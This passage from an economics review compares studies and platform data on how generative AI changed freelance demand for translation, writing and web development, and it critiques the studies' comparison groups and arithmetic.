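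They also name four trades that seem to have passed their inflection point between the two releases: information security, financial planning, community management and corporate law. Each gained at first but has a negative estimate for GPT-4. The negative estimates for information security and financial planning are significant only at the 10 percent level, and those for community management and corporate law are indistinguishable from zero. In the conference version, only information security reaches the 10 percent level.

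### American developers and experienced translators

Web developers in the United States gained more than those elsewhere. By the study's conversion, their jobs rose by about 16 percent, compared with about 6 percent for developers in other countries. The American developers' extra gain in earnings is significant only at the 10 percent level. Among translators, location made no difference.

Qiao and colleagues expected American web developers to gain more than developers elsewhere, because they had better access to ChatGPT and knew it better. They did not expect the same for translators, since skill with AI does not bring back a client who has stopped hiring. The American developers' larger gain is the best evidence in the study that AI itself helped developers. A slump in construction design would not explain it, since American designers fared about the same as designers elsewhere. However,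 Qiao and colleagues did not record who used ChatGPT, and American developers may have had other advantages in 2023, such as clients who wanted to hire closer to home.

Experience mattered for translators but not for developers. The researchers called freelancers experienced if they had accepted more jobs than the median before ChatGPT's release. Jobs fell by about 14 percent for experienced translators and about 4 percent for the rest. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT may translate so well that experience no longer helps translators win extra work, or that experienced translators may have expected trouble and begun to leave.

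Part of the difference may also arise simply because the study measures experience by how much work people had, not how good they were, and translators who had more jobs could lose more of them. The data also show only that experienced translators accepted fewer translation jobs on the platform, although the abstract suggests that they left it.

### Planning as an explanation

Qiao and colleagues chose translation and web development because they expected opposite effects. They attribute the result to the planning and variety of skills that a website requires, though they measured neither. Their records contain each job's price, dates, title and rating, but not the number of steps it involved or whether the freelancer used AI. The estimates would look the same if web developers had gained for any other reason.

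The eleven other trades, used as an informal test, fit the explanation only partly. Project management gained work, as expected for a trade that is largely planning. But community management and tagging also gained, although labeling content is among the narrowest and best-specified kinds of freelance work. Contract lawyers gained too, even though much of their work is text. Language tutors and interpreters lost jobs, even though they mostly work with people in live conversation, which Qiao and colleagues count as a protection against AI.

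A better test would compare jobs within a single trade. If planning protects developers, those who build whole sites should have done better after ChatGPT than those who fix small errors for a fixed fee. The study's data separate hourly jobs from fixed-price ones, which is a rough proxy for this difference because clients tend to pay by the hour when they can't define the work in advance. The researchers could have checked whether hourly translation jobs held up better than fixed-price ones, and whether developers' gains came mostly from hourly work.

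## Studies that disagree about programming work

Among the main studies of freelance platforms after ChatGPT's release, only the one by Qiao and colleagues found that web developers gained work. Another found that job posts for software, app and web work fell by about a fifth. A third found no overall change in work where AI should help people rather than replace them. A fourth looked at writers and gives no separate result for developers. All of them use data that end in 2023, so later AI models and AI agents can't explain the disagreement.

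### Posts for software and web jobs

For *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) collected almost 1.4 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large global platform. They counted posts, which clients write, because the number of jobs a freelancer wins also depends on the competition.

Clients on this platform mark each post with skill tags, such as "Video Editing". The researchers used an algorithm that groups tags that often appear in the same posts, and treated each group as one type of work. They found 42 types, 15 of them common, and built their main analysis on eight:

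| Class | Types of work |
|---|---|
| Automation-prone | writing; software, app and web development; engineering |
| Image-generating | graphic design; 3D modelling |
| Manual-intensive | data entry; video services; audio services |

The researchers therefore grouped web development with all other software and app work, a category that made up about 35 percent of posts before ChatGPT. Their engineering category is mostly electrical engineering jobs that need some coding. They left out translation because tools like Google Translate had already affected it, and cryptocurrency work because that industry was in a downturn.

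Manual-intensive jobs serve as the comparison group because language models should affect them least. They score well below automation-prone jobs on an index of exposure to language models, and hardly anyone searched Google for ChatGPT together with one of the manual job types. The name is a little misleading, though, because data entry on a freelance platform is remote work with spreadsheets, and AI may well reduce it too. According to *Will AI Take Your Job?* in Communications of the ACM, Demirci thinks the jobs least likely to disappear soon rely on physical presence, manual skills or nuanced human contact.

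In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, posts for automation-prone jobs fell by 21 percent relative to manual-intensive ones. The researchers estimated the fall for each type of work in four ways (their coefficients appear here as percentages):

| Method | Writing | Software, app and web development | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences (main estimate) | −30% | −21% | −10% |
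| Regression designed for counts | −32% | −16% | −21% |
| Version that lets effects vary between groups and over time | −21% | −17% | −10% |
| Synthetic comparison group | −24% | −15% | −8% |

The main estimate for engineering is not statistically significant. Demirci and colleagues think zeros in the data may explain why it differs from the count regression, since about half of the weekly country totals include no engineering posts.

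The estimates for software vary less and are all statistically significant, but they come from comparing one type of work with three others. That comparison could not distinguish an effect of ChatGPT from a downturn in the software industry, even one much milder than the downturn in cryptocurrency.

The estimated loss of software work also depends heavily on which types of work it is compared with. In the study, the average logarithm of weekly posts per country fell after ChatGPT by 0.36 for software, 0.24 for data entry, and 0.07 each for video and audio services. The last three are the comparison types, and their average fall was 0.13, so software fell by 0.23 more, which is the published estimate. The estimated fall in software posts would be about 11 percent if the comparison were data entry alone, and about 25 percent if it were video services alone. Video work grew from 2.9 to 3.9 percent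 of all posts, and if something unrelated to AI caused that growth, the study overstates the loss in software.

These estimates also weight small and large countries equally. The three manual types together rose from 12.4 to 13.6 percent of posts, while software fell from 35.3 to 33.7 percent. By these totals, software posts fell by about 13 percent relative to manual ones, so the loss was probably smaller in the countries where most clients are.

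Among clients who posted both before and after ChatGPT's release, the maximum budget for automation-prone jobs rose by about 6 percent relative to manual ones, and the number of bids per post rose by about 9 percent. The journal version, *Who is AI replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025), describes the remaining jobs as more complex and better paid. The working paper's evidence for complexity is a rise of only half a percent in the number of skill tags per post. Zhu, writing for Imperial College London, calls it a "hunch" that AI is replacing the simpler, shorter jobs. If so, budgets may have risen only because the mix of jobs changed.

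### Writers and top freelancers on Upwork

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 79,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. They treated writing, proofreading and copyediting as the occupations that ChatGPT affected most. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in these occupations took 2 percent fewer contracts per month than those in less affected occupations and earned about 5 percent less.

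Much of the gap between these small losses and the 30 percent fall in writing posts comes from the calculation. Hui and colleagues used a log-like transformation that accepts zeros, so their estimates have the problem that Chen and Roth describe. Zeros are common in the freelance data because the freelancers started a job in only 18 percent of months. When Hui and colleagues reran the analysis with a Poisson regression, a remedy Chen and Roth recommend, contracts fell by an estimated 14 percent (a coefficient of −0.154), with a margin of error from about 4 to 24 percent.

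The sample also leaves out anyone who had closed their account by April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. The researchers write in their Brookings article that the losses were still growing when the data ended.

Translators and web developers appear to be in this study's comparison group. The study would therefore underestimate writers' losses if developers were also losing work and overestimate them if developers were gaining work, but it doesn't help determine which happened.

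Its most surprising result is that the best freelancers lost more work. Contracts fell by about 4 percent for freelancers with Upwork's "Top Rated" badge and by about 2 percent for those without it. Freelancers with higher past income, hourly rates or success rates also lost more contracts, although some of the estimates for earnings are too noisy to be sure. Part of the difference may arise only because busier freelancers have more to lose, as with Qiao and colleagues' experienced translators. Hui and colleagues suggest that AI may have helped weaker writers catch up, and that the best writers didn't cut their higher prices much when a cheap substitute appeared.

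Newer data support the idea that a good record protects freelancers less than it used to. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, analysed 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They estimated how well a freelancer's education, experience, skills and ratings predicted clients' choices. In the job categories most exposed to AI, the importance of this information fell by 7.8 percent relative to unexposed categories, and this decline grew over time. The profiles all date from March 2026, so they only approximate what clients saw in earlier years.

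### A direct test of the split

The most direct test of the claim about translators and web developers is by Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*. They collected more than 3 million posts from a large platform between January 2021 and September 2023, and used a language model to group them into 116 clusters by the skills that clients asked for. Then they gave each cluster one of three labels, based on what language models could do when ChatGPT came out:

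| Label | Can a non-expert with a language model do the job about as well as an expert? | Can a language model at least halve an expert's time? | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutable | yes | not part of the definition | 12 |
| Complementary | no | yes | 59 |
| Unaffected | no | no | 45 |

Unlike the model by Qiao and colleagues, the definitions separate what a client can do with AI from what a professional can do with it. The substitutable clusters are mostly writing and translation. The complementary ones include web development, web design and most other programming.

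Two of the researchers labelled clusters independently and agreed on 55 that they were confident about. They adjusted their instructions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, until it matched 93 percent of those labels, then used it on all the clusters and checked its reasoning by hand. The 93 percent probably overstates the method's accuracy, because the test left out the clusters that people found hard to judge. The researchers also did the labelling in 2024, after reading the studies by Demirci, Hui and Qiao and their colleagues. They tried to consider only what AI could do in November 2022, but knowing which trades had lost work may have influenced them.

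Substitutable posts fell by 24 to 25 percent relative to unaffected ones, depending on the version of the analysis. The relative fall was about 25 percent for jobs that clients expected to take up to three weeks, while longer jobs showed no significant change. In absolute terms, unaffected posts grew by 17 percent. Teutloff and colleagues subtract 17 from 24 to conclude that substitutable posts fell by 7 percent, but the two changes should be multiplied (1.17 × 0.76 ≈ 0.89), which gives a fall of about 11 percent.

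For complementary work, the estimate is −5 percent, with a margin of error from about −14 to +5 percent. AI should have helped people in these 59 clusters finish their jobs in half the time or less, but clients did not respond by posting noticeably more of these jobs than of unaffected ones. The results therefore support the claim about translators well, but not the claim about developers.

One reason may be that clients were not offered lower prices. Their budgets for complementary jobs hardly changed relative to those for unaffected jobs, so there is no sign of the price drop that the productivity effect depends on. The labels also describe only what a language model could do, and the study has no data on whether freelancers used one.

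Individual clusters differed widely from the average. Posts for AI-powered chatbots rose by 179 percent, and those for machine learning by 24 percent (29 percent in another passage of the paper). Clients wanted chatbots because language models had made them much more useful, so the growth in chatbot posts is closer to Acemoglu and Restrepo's reinstatement effect, in which technology creates new tasks, than to a gain from faster coding.

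Within programming, the clusters for JavaScript, HTML and CSS, the three basic languages of web pages, did worst. Ordinary front-end work therefore fared worse than the average for complementary work. Teutloff and colleagues note that the same languages were among the most affected on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They also warn that some individual clusters were already growing or shrinking before ChatGPT, which makes estimates for individual clusters less reliable than the averages. Even so, the result is the opposite of what one would expect if AI had brought web developers more work.

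Clients also posted about 15 percent fewer jobs for novices in complementary clusters, relative to unaffected work, while the number of posts for intermediate and experienced freelancers did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that companies' junior staff may be using AI to do work that the companies used to give to novice freelancers.

Experience gave no such protection in substitutable clusters, where posts for novices fell by 17 percent and posts for experienced freelancers by 26 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Hui and colleagues found a similar result for top writers. Experience seems to have made freelancers safer in 2023 when clients still needed to hire one.

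Applicants per post rose by about 22 percent in substitutable clusters and 7 percent in complementary ones, relative to unaffected work. Nearly all of the increase in the substitutable clusters came from the fall in posts. Developers also faced somewhat more competition.

### The four studies side by side

| Study | Platform | Period | Outcome | Comparison group | Translation | Web work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
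| Qiao and colleagues | one large platform | May–Oct 2022, Jan–Oct 2023 | jobs and earnings per freelancer | construction designers | −9% jobs, −30% earnings | +6% jobs, +67% earnings |
| Demirci and colleagues | unnamed global platform | Jul 2021–Jul 2023 | fixed-price job posts | data entry, video and audio services | left out | −21%, together with other software and apps |
| Hui and colleagues | Upwork | Jan 2022–Apr 2023 | contracts and earnings per freelancer | less affected occupations | no separate result (writing and editing: −2% contracts, −5% earnings) | no separate result |
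| Teutloff and colleagues | unnamed global platform | Jan 2021–Sep 2023 | job posts | 45 unaffected skill clusters | −23% for Western European languages | no significant change in complementary work; JavaScript, HTML and CSS worst within programming |

*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023), by Liu and colleagues, uses posts, bids and transactions from one leading platform. Hui and colleagues' average estimate is a fall of 3.87 percent.

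None of the four studies in the table observed whether a client who stopped hiring had switched to AI. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) comes closer because it tracks thousands of companies' spending on both freelance marketplaces and AI providers from 2021 to 2025.

### How web work can rise in one study and fall in another

The number of posts can fall while the number of jobs rises, because clients often post a job and then hire nobody. In Demirci and colleagues' data, they hired someone for as few as a quarter of posts. Suppose clients post 1,000 web jobs and fill 250, then later post 800 and fill 265. Posts have fallen by 20 percent and jobs have risen by 6 percent, about what the two studies found. This could happen if the clients who left were mostly people with small budgets and vague plans, who can now try out their ideas with ChatGPT. But the share of posts that clients fill would have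 to rise from 25 to 33 percent in less than a year, which is a large increase, so this probably explains only part of the gap between the studies.

The studies may also disagree because Qiao and colleagues tracked developers who already had work before ChatGPT, whereas a count of posts covers jobs that anyone could win. For example, established developers could go from 70 jobs to 75, a 7 percent gain, while the whole market shrank from 100 jobs to 90. Teutloff and colleagues found a 15 percent fall in complementary posts that invited novices, which fits this explanation, but the effect looks small. Only 8 percent of complementary posts invited novices, so the fall frees up little more than 1 percent of the work.

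The choice of comparison group probably matters more. Web developers gained work relative to construction designers. Complementary work stayed about level relative to 45 clusters of unaffected work, and software work fell by a fifth relative to data entry, video and audio. These results may partly reflect what was happening to designers and video editors. Qiao and colleagues' own estimates for thirteen trades also put web development slightly below the middle. The comparison with 45 clusters is the most trustworthy of the three because a boom or slump in any single trade has little effect on it.

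The platforms themselves may also have differed. In Demirci and colleagues' data, the average number of posts fell in all eight types of work, while on Teutloff and colleagues' platform even complementary posts grew by about 12 percent in absolute terms. A declining platform may lose its software clients first, for example because they find it easier to move elsewhere, and those clients would then still be hiring developers on another website.

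The studies also define programming differently. Demirci and colleagues grouped all software work together, so growth in chatbot work could partly offset a fall in work on ordinary websites. Qiao and colleagues looked only at web development. This difference can't explain the disagreement, because it should make Demirci and colleagues' result the more favourable one.

The method of payment is also unlikely to explain the disagreement. Demirci and colleagues' main analysis covers only fixed-price jobs, about 80 percent of their sample, and web developers often work by the hour. However, they report similar results in a separate check that includes hourly jobs.

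Taken together, the evidence from 2023 suggests that clients' demand for web work was flat or falling relative to other freelance work, and that established developers may have done better than the market as a whole. In Chin and colleagues' newer figures, web development lost more of its share of Upwork posts than any other category, which fits that reading better than it fits a lasting gain.

### Why translation falls wherever researchers measure it

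Only two of the four studies give a figure for translation, and both show a fall. The choice of comparison group does not easily explain these losses. In Demirci and colleagues' data, switching the comparison group from data entry to video services changes the estimate for software by 0.17 log points, enough to turn a small gain for web developers into a loss. Teutloff and colleagues' estimate for Western European translation is about −0.26, so it would still be negative after an upward shift of that size.

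Whether a study counts posts or jobs also makes little difference for translation. A shop owner who uses ChatGPT to translate a product page neither posts a job nor hires anyone. But the same owner may try out a website idea with AI and then hire a developer to finish it.

Llanos-Paredes and Frey found that the decline also began long before ChatGPT. Language models then improved a substitute that clients already knew how to use. Translators might have kept losing work without ChatGPT, which is a reason for some caution about the size of its effect. But Teutloff and colleagues found that substitutable clusters as a group followed nearly the same trend as unaffected ones before its release.

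The differences between languages are the best sign that AI caused much of the fall. Demand for translation fell more in Western European languages, which language models handle better, than in less common ones such as Arabic and Hebrew. A general slump in freelance work would not explain this pattern. However, posts for Spanish localisation and translation did not fall significantly, even though language models are good at Spanish. Localisation includes adapting a text to its readers' customs and expectations, and Teutloff and colleagues think this need for nuance kept demand fairly stable.

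## Small and large contracts within each trade

Jobs within one trade can have very different prospects, as the fairly steady demand for Spanish translation and localisation suggests. If AI mainly replaces work that a client can specify in advance, it should replace some jobs but not others in both translation and web development.

### Four jobs in two trades

Suppose the shop with the German product page has four jobs to give out:

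| | Easy to specify in advance | Hard to specify in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | translate a product page into German | adapt an English advertising campaign for Japan |
| Web development | move a button that covers the price on phones | plan and build the online store |

To fix the button, the owner can give a chatbot the page's code and a screenshot, paste in the corrected code and look at the page on a phone. If the button still covers the price, the owner can ask again. A one-page site with opening hours and a map is nearly as easy to make. These small web jobs may suit self-service better than the German page does, because an owner who can't check the German can still see whether the button is in the right place.

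OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) gives a similar example of a marketer who troubleshoots a website without waiting for a developer. In more than 800,000 messages from US ChatGPT users, 16.8 percent of the work-related ones were about another occupation's tasks. This percentage doesn't measure lost jobs, since many of these users would otherwise have asked a colleague or left the problem alone.

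The Japanese campaign is much harder to hand to a chatbot. Someone has to decide whether the joke in the slogan works, which holidays matter and whether the photographs suit the new customers. The shop can't describe the right answer beforehand and may learn it only from sales. By del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' test, the button is a simple task, while the campaign is complex because it needs specialist knowledge and a lot of context and has no clear goal.

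Studies that compare whole trades can easily miss this, because trades differ in their mix of small and large jobs. In the example below, AI replaces 30 percent of jobs that cost up to $500 and no others. The split between small and large jobs is invented, but the average prices are close to those in Qiao and colleagues' records.

| Out of 100 jobs before AI | Translation | Web development |
|---|---|---|
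| Small jobs, at an average of $150 | 80 | 30 |
| Larger jobs | 20, at an average of $1,000 | 70, at an average of $3,100 |
| Average price of all jobs | $320 | $2,215 |
| Jobs lost | 24% | 9% |
| Client spending lost | 11% | 0.6% |

Translation loses far more work than web development, although AI affects small jobs the same way in both trades. Differences in the mix of small and large jobs could therefore explain much of the gap, but they couldn't increase developers' work.

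Price is only a rough guide to how well a client can specify a job. A 100,000-word manual costs €8,000 at Tradonline's lowest rate and about $6 to $12 as raw machine translation. It is 50 times as long as the product page but hardly more open-ended. Length makes it harder to keep technical terms consistent, but a client can give the AI tool a glossary. A website 50 times as expensive as the button fix has many more parts, and they have to work together, so a high price probably protects developers better than translators.

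### Contracts of $500 or less on Upwork

When Upwork's managers presented the company's results for the first quarter of 2026, they reported weaker client activity in contracts of $500 and below, where some customers were using AI tools, according to the financial news site Barchart. Chief executive Hayden Brown called the overall effect of AI "marginally a net headwind". The invented example shows how the effect could look marginal to Upwork, which earns most from large contracts, while many freelancers who depend on small ones lose a lot of work.

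They also offered explanations other than AI. Demand slowed from late February to early April, and customers blamed tariffs, energy prices and interest rates. According to the automatic summary in MarketBeat's *Upwork Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, the weakness was concentrated in very small businesses and in contracts under $500. Very small businesses probably post the smallest contracts and have the least money to spare when costs rise. Tighter budgets would explain a slowdown that began within a few weeks at least as well as a gradual switch to AI would.

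Upwork's figures for larger work look better. According to MarketBeat's summary, spending through Business Plus, a service for the larger firms among small and medium-sized businesses, rose 34 percent from the previous quarter. Some of that increase may come from existing clients changing plans. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports that second-quarter revenue fell 2 percent to $191.7 million, but spending per active client rose 5 percent to a record $5,230, and the average hourly contract reached a record 100 hours.

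Averages like these rise when small clients leave, even if nobody spends more. Suppose 95 clients spend $5,230 each and five spend $300 each, for an average of about $4,980. If the five leave, the average rises by 5 percent, the same increase that Upwork reported. PYMNTS notes that Upwork had fewer active clients and less overall volume, so at least part of the record average probably came from small clients leaving.

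Fiverr's figures are more persuasive because they count clients instead of averaging their spending. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reports that Fiverr had 21.9 percent fewer active buyers in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The number of clients who completed projects worth more than $1,000 rose by 13 percent. Losing small clients can't raise that number, but inflation and Fiverr's efforts to attract bigger clients can.

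These figures all cover whole platforms, but there is some evidence from within the two fields. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reports, based on Upwork data, that demand for repetitive coding had dipped while clients still wanted experienced developers for complex projects. Freelancers who needed coding skills for at least a quarter of their work earned 11 percent more for the same jobs than in November 2022. US consumer prices rose by about 8 percent over the same period, so the real gain was about 3 percent. The University of Copenhagen's *AI creates new winners and losers in the labour market*, a summary of Teutloff and colleagues' study, likewise lists simple programming alongside translation and copywriting among the skills that lost demand. In that study, demand for substitutable work fell most sharply for jobs lasting one to three weeks.

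The evidence on large contracts in language work is weaker. TechIntelPro reported in 2025 that content writing on Upwork had grown by 15 percent and language tutoring and interpretation by 162 percent, both because of high-value work. Upwork defines high-value work as contracts of at least $1,000, and its figures compare new US contracts from August 1 to 25 with those from the same days in July. A category with few large contracts can more than double by chance in under a month. Tutors and interpreters also work with live speech, so growth in their work is weak evidence about demand for large written translations.

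The evidence suggests that, at least in programming, AI's effect depends on the kind of job and not only on the trade. None of these sources separates contracts by both trade and size, so they can't show whether a $2,000 translation is as safe as a $2,000 website.

### What Vollna's counts can show

Vollna, a company that collects data on Upwork job posts, analysed more than 2.2 million posts from 2025. According to 虎嗅网, the number of posts fell in 11 of 12 main categories, with writing down 32 percent and IT and networking down 27 percent, compared with 20 percent for translation.

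虎嗅网 gives no separate figure for web development, and IT and networking is a poor substitute because it includes work such as running companies' computer systems. Vollna counted 19.1 percent fewer posts across Upwork in the first half of 2026, apparently compared with the first half of 2025. Chin and colleagues found that web development's share of posts shrank by 1.98 percentage points between the same two periods. Because web development's share shrank while total posts fell, its posts probably fell by more than 19.1 percent. If web development started with 15 percent of all posts, a figure made up for illustration, its posts would have fallen by about 30 percent.

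Translation was not among the fifteen categories that lost the most share in Chin and colleagues' study. It may still have shrunk a lot, because a small category can lose much of its share without losing many percentage points. If translation fell from 1 percent of posts to 0.8 percent, it would lose a fifth of its share but only 0.2 points.

A count like Vollna's has no comparison group, so it shows that freelancers had fewer posts to bid on but not how much of the fall AI caused. The count would also fall if Upwork removed more low-quality and scam posts than before, even with just as much work on offer from real clients. OpenAI, which supplies Upwork with AI models, describes how the number of job posts grew as AI improved and how Upwork then used the models to find such posts.

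Vollna's figures for entry-level jobs come closer to a comparison. Entry-level posts fell 29.3 percent in the first half of 2026, from 106,485 to 75,268, while posts across the whole market fell 19.1 percent. Relative to the market, entry-level posts fell by about 13 percent. Their share of all posts had already dropped from almost 15 percent in 2024 to less than 9 percent in 2025. Clients choose the label, so part of the change may come from clients now asking for more experience for the same job. A downturn that hurts very small businesses most would also reduce cheap, simple jobs more than others.

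In writing, in design, and in sales and marketing, the median upper limit of the hourly budgets in expert-level posts also fell by about $5 between 2024 and 2025. These budgets are what clients offered, not what freelancers earned.

### Companies that moved money from freelancers to AI

Counts of posts can't show where clients' money went, but *Payrolls to Prompts* comes closer to doing so. Its author, Ryan Stevens, works at Ramp, which provides businesses with payment cards and handles their bills. He followed firms that had paid a freelance platform in each of the first two quarters of 2022. The platforms were Upwork, Fiverr and five others, and he counted payments to two AI providers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

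Freelance platforms' share of the firms' total spending fell from 0.66 percent at the end of 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025, while the two AI providers' share rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the firms that used the platforms in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

AI spending therefore rose by more than five times as much as freelance spending fell, so most of the money for AI must have come from elsewhere in these firms' budgets. The fall in freelance spending may also look too large because of how Stevens chose the firms. The sample includes companies that paid a freelancer to build a website in early 2022 and may not need another in 2025, but it leaves out companies that first used a platform in 2024. Even without AI, the average firm in such a sample would probably spend less on freelancers over time.

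To isolate AI's effect, Stevens compared firms that had relied heavily on freelance platforms with those that had used them little. By the third quarter of 2025, the platforms' share of spending had fallen 15 percentage points more among the heaviest users than among the lightest, and the AI providers' share had risen 0.8 points more. He estimates that these heavy users spent about $0.03 more on AI for every dollar they cut from freelance spending.

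The price of that replacement is very uncertain. The estimate for the next heaviest users is ten times as high, at $0.30 for every dollar. The figures also leave out the time employees spend writing prompts and checking results, and any payments to Google or Microsoft for AI. A firm that hires a freelancer directly looks as if it had replaced that person with AI. The heaviest users were already spending significantly more on platforms in late 2021 than in early 2022, so some of the later fall in their spending may have begun before ChatGPT.

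Ramp Economics Lab's *AI's First Substitution* describes the jobs that AI replaces as well-scoped and requiring little knowledge of the company, such as writing a blog post, designing a logo or fixing code. This puts small programming jobs in the same group as small writing jobs. The description is plausible, but payment records show only the firm, the platform and the amount, so they can't confirm what the work was.

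### Bigger AI projects at nearly the same hourly rate

On November 10, 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* presented a joint study by OpenAI and Upwork that compared ChatGPT use with job posts in 63 categories. Demand moved as simple substitution predicts in 43 of them. If ChatGPT use had nothing to do with demand, roughly half would do so by chance.

The study also compared posts that involve AI with other posts in the same subcategory and month. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports the results:

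| AI-related work compared with other work | Difference |
|---|---|
| Budget in fixed-price posts | about 52% higher |
| Midpoint of the hourly rate in posts | 1.5% higher |
| Hours in the first 90 days of hourly contracts | about 41% more |

These figures suggest that clients are buying more work rather than paying more for AI skills. If a fixed budget is hours multiplied by an hourly price, then a 52 percent higher budget and a 1.5 percent higher rate imply about 50 percent more hours. That is fairly close to the 41 percent measured in hourly contracts, although the two numbers come from different jobs.

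AI projects may be larger because they combine more kinds of task. According to OpenAI's summary, clients are combining tasks in new ways, and Makhana Mornings gives the example of a software job that includes a prototype, a connection to the client's existing system, testing and documentation. Selection could produce the same pattern. Clients may do small AI-related jobs themselves with ChatGPT and never post them, which leaves the larger ones on Upwork. Companies that ask for AI may also be bigger and have bigger projects. The study adjusts for the type of work and the month but, as Makhana Mornings points out, it describes associations, not causes.

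Hourly rates probably stay close to normal because so many freelancers can offer AI skills. 虎嗅网 cites a survey showing that the share of Fiverr freelancers using AI tools rose from 63 percent in 2024 to 76 percent in 2025. On the platform Freelancer, projects involving generative AI received 1.88 times as many bids as ordinary ones.

OpenAI and Upwork, the companies behind the study, both benefit if readers conclude that AI makes freelance jobs bigger. OpenAI sells tools that may be replacing freelancers, and Upwork earns money when clients keep hiring freelancers. The two are also business partners. Upwork uses OpenAI's models, and The AI Economy's *You Can Now Use Upwork in ChatGPT to Find Freelancers* (2026) describes how clients can draft an Upwork job post inside ChatGPT. Still, the study reports a large loss of share for web development and almost no hourly premium for AI work, which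 neither company would have wanted to advertise.

### New work that AI creates

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, new tasks can replace lost ones, and freelance platforms now list many jobs that might count as new tasks. Upwork's *In-Demand Skills 2026* reports that, among its fastest-growing skills, demand for those that mention AI grew by 109 percent in a year, compared with 23 percent for the rest. Demand for data labeling, in which people mark up examples for AI systems to learn from, grew by 154 percent. Labeling is often narrow and well specified, so a need for planning can't be protecting it from automation.

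Some of the new work replaces ordinary web development. The Jerusalem Post's *A 2,267% surge in demand for this profession* reports that searches on Fiverr for experts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose by 938 percent between November 2025 and April 2026. Searches for "vibe coding", or building software by describing it to an AI tool, rose by 61 percent. These figures count searches rather than orders, and a few extra searches can produce a rise of hundreds of percent for a service that hardly anyone looked for before.

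Growth in AI work doesn't always bring better pay. According to 虎嗅网, the number of Upwork contracts in generative AI and creative production rose by 90 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while the average income per contract fell by 13 percent. Total income from these contracts therefore rose by about 65 percent. Income from the most basic AI tasks fell by 28 percent. For professionals who use AI to improve their services, Upwork (2026) reports that the amount of work grew by 72 percent and income by only 22 percent. If both figures cover the same contracts, income per unit of work fell by 29 percent, even though Upwork says that AI raises the premium on work that depends on judgment.

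One freelancer who did well is Marcus Grimm, who has more than 20 years of experience in marketing automation. According to 虎嗅网's retelling of a case that Upwork published, AI cut the time he spent on each client from ten hours a week to five. He still worked about 40 hours a week, but only because he went from about four clients to eight. He charged some of the new clients a 20 percent higher rate.

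Clients also pay people to repair what AI has made. *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (Southern, 2026) relays findings from The Guardian, including freelancers' complaints that clients offer too little for this work. InternetUA's *Компанії наймають фрилансерів виправляти помилки ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same report, says listings for this work rose 87 percent on Freelancer.com and 70 percent on Upwork. Repair posts in software and web development have reached 8.3 times their 2023 level. But Freelancer.com had only 10,760 repair posts across all trades from August 2025 to June 2026, or about 1,000 a month.

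Repair jobs are often small but hard to specify, so contract size is a poor guide to the work involved. The illustrator Todd Van Linda turned down about $500 to fix 13 to 15 AI-generated pictures for a children's book. The client expected each picture to take 15 minutes. At that speed, 14 pictures would have paid about $143 an hour, more than twice his usual $65. But another freelancer, Nathan McConnell, found that correcting one AI-generated picture for a set of tarot cards could take two to three hours. At two hours each, the children's book would have paid about $18 an hour.

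## Freelancers changing trades and competing on price

Translators and writers who lose work to AI can leave freelancing, take jobs correcting AI output or try another trade. Programming is attractive because clients post a lot of it on the same platforms, it pays more than most other work, and a chatbot can write code that a newcomer hasn't learned to write. If enough people switch, web developers can lose income while clients order as many websites as before.

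### How newcomers can lower developers' income

Suppose clients on a platform order 100 small websites a month at $600 each, and 50 developers each bid on 40 of them. AI then cuts the time per site from 20 hours to 16. Ten former translators start building websites, bidding and winning as often as everyone else, and the extra competition lowers the price by 5 percent.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
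| Websites ordered | 100 | 100 |
| Developers | 50 | 60 |
| Bids per post | 20 | 24 |
| Price per website | $600 | $570 |
| Websites per developer | 2 | 1.67 |
| Paid hours per developer | 40 | 26.7 |
| Income per paid hour | $30 | $35.60 |
| Monthly income per developer | $1,200 | $950 |

Output per hour has risen by 25 percent and income per paid hour by 19 percent, but monthly income has fallen by 21 percent. The hourly gain nearly disappears if developers count their unpaid work. If each proposal takes half an hour, they earned $20 per hour before and earn about $20.40 now. Qiao and colleagues' model omits this effect because it keeps the number of workers fixed.

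Many newcomers would probably win fewer jobs than experienced developers. According to *From Producing to Validating* (2026), freelancers use generative AI to explore unfamiliar skills but don't trust it as their main teacher, because its answers are inconsistent, often miss the context and take time to check.

Clients can also use AI for work outside their own occupation, so the tool that helps a translator bid on a website job may help the shop owner build the site without a developer.

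### Bids fell less than job posts

In *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, Liu and colleagues looked for this kind of crowding. They collected the job posts, bids and completed transactions on one large platform from September 2021 to August 2023, and grouped the jobs into 1,082 submarkets with similar skill requirements. They scored how closely each submarket's skills match what language models can do and counted 917 as exposed to AI, which left only 165 for comparison.

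After ChatGPT's release, posts in exposed submarkets fell by about 20 percent relative to the others, bids by about 15 percent and the value of completed contracts by about 27 percent. The researchers reported these falls as 22.1, 16.8 and 31.5 percent because they read changes in logarithms directly as percentages.

Bids fell less than posts, so each remaining post attracted more bids on average, though the direction of this change is more certain than its size. The two falls imply a rise of about 5 percent in bids per post, but the study's direct estimate converts to 15 percent. The gap probably comes from the study adding 1 to each number before taking the logarithm, which distorts the results for submarkets with few posts.

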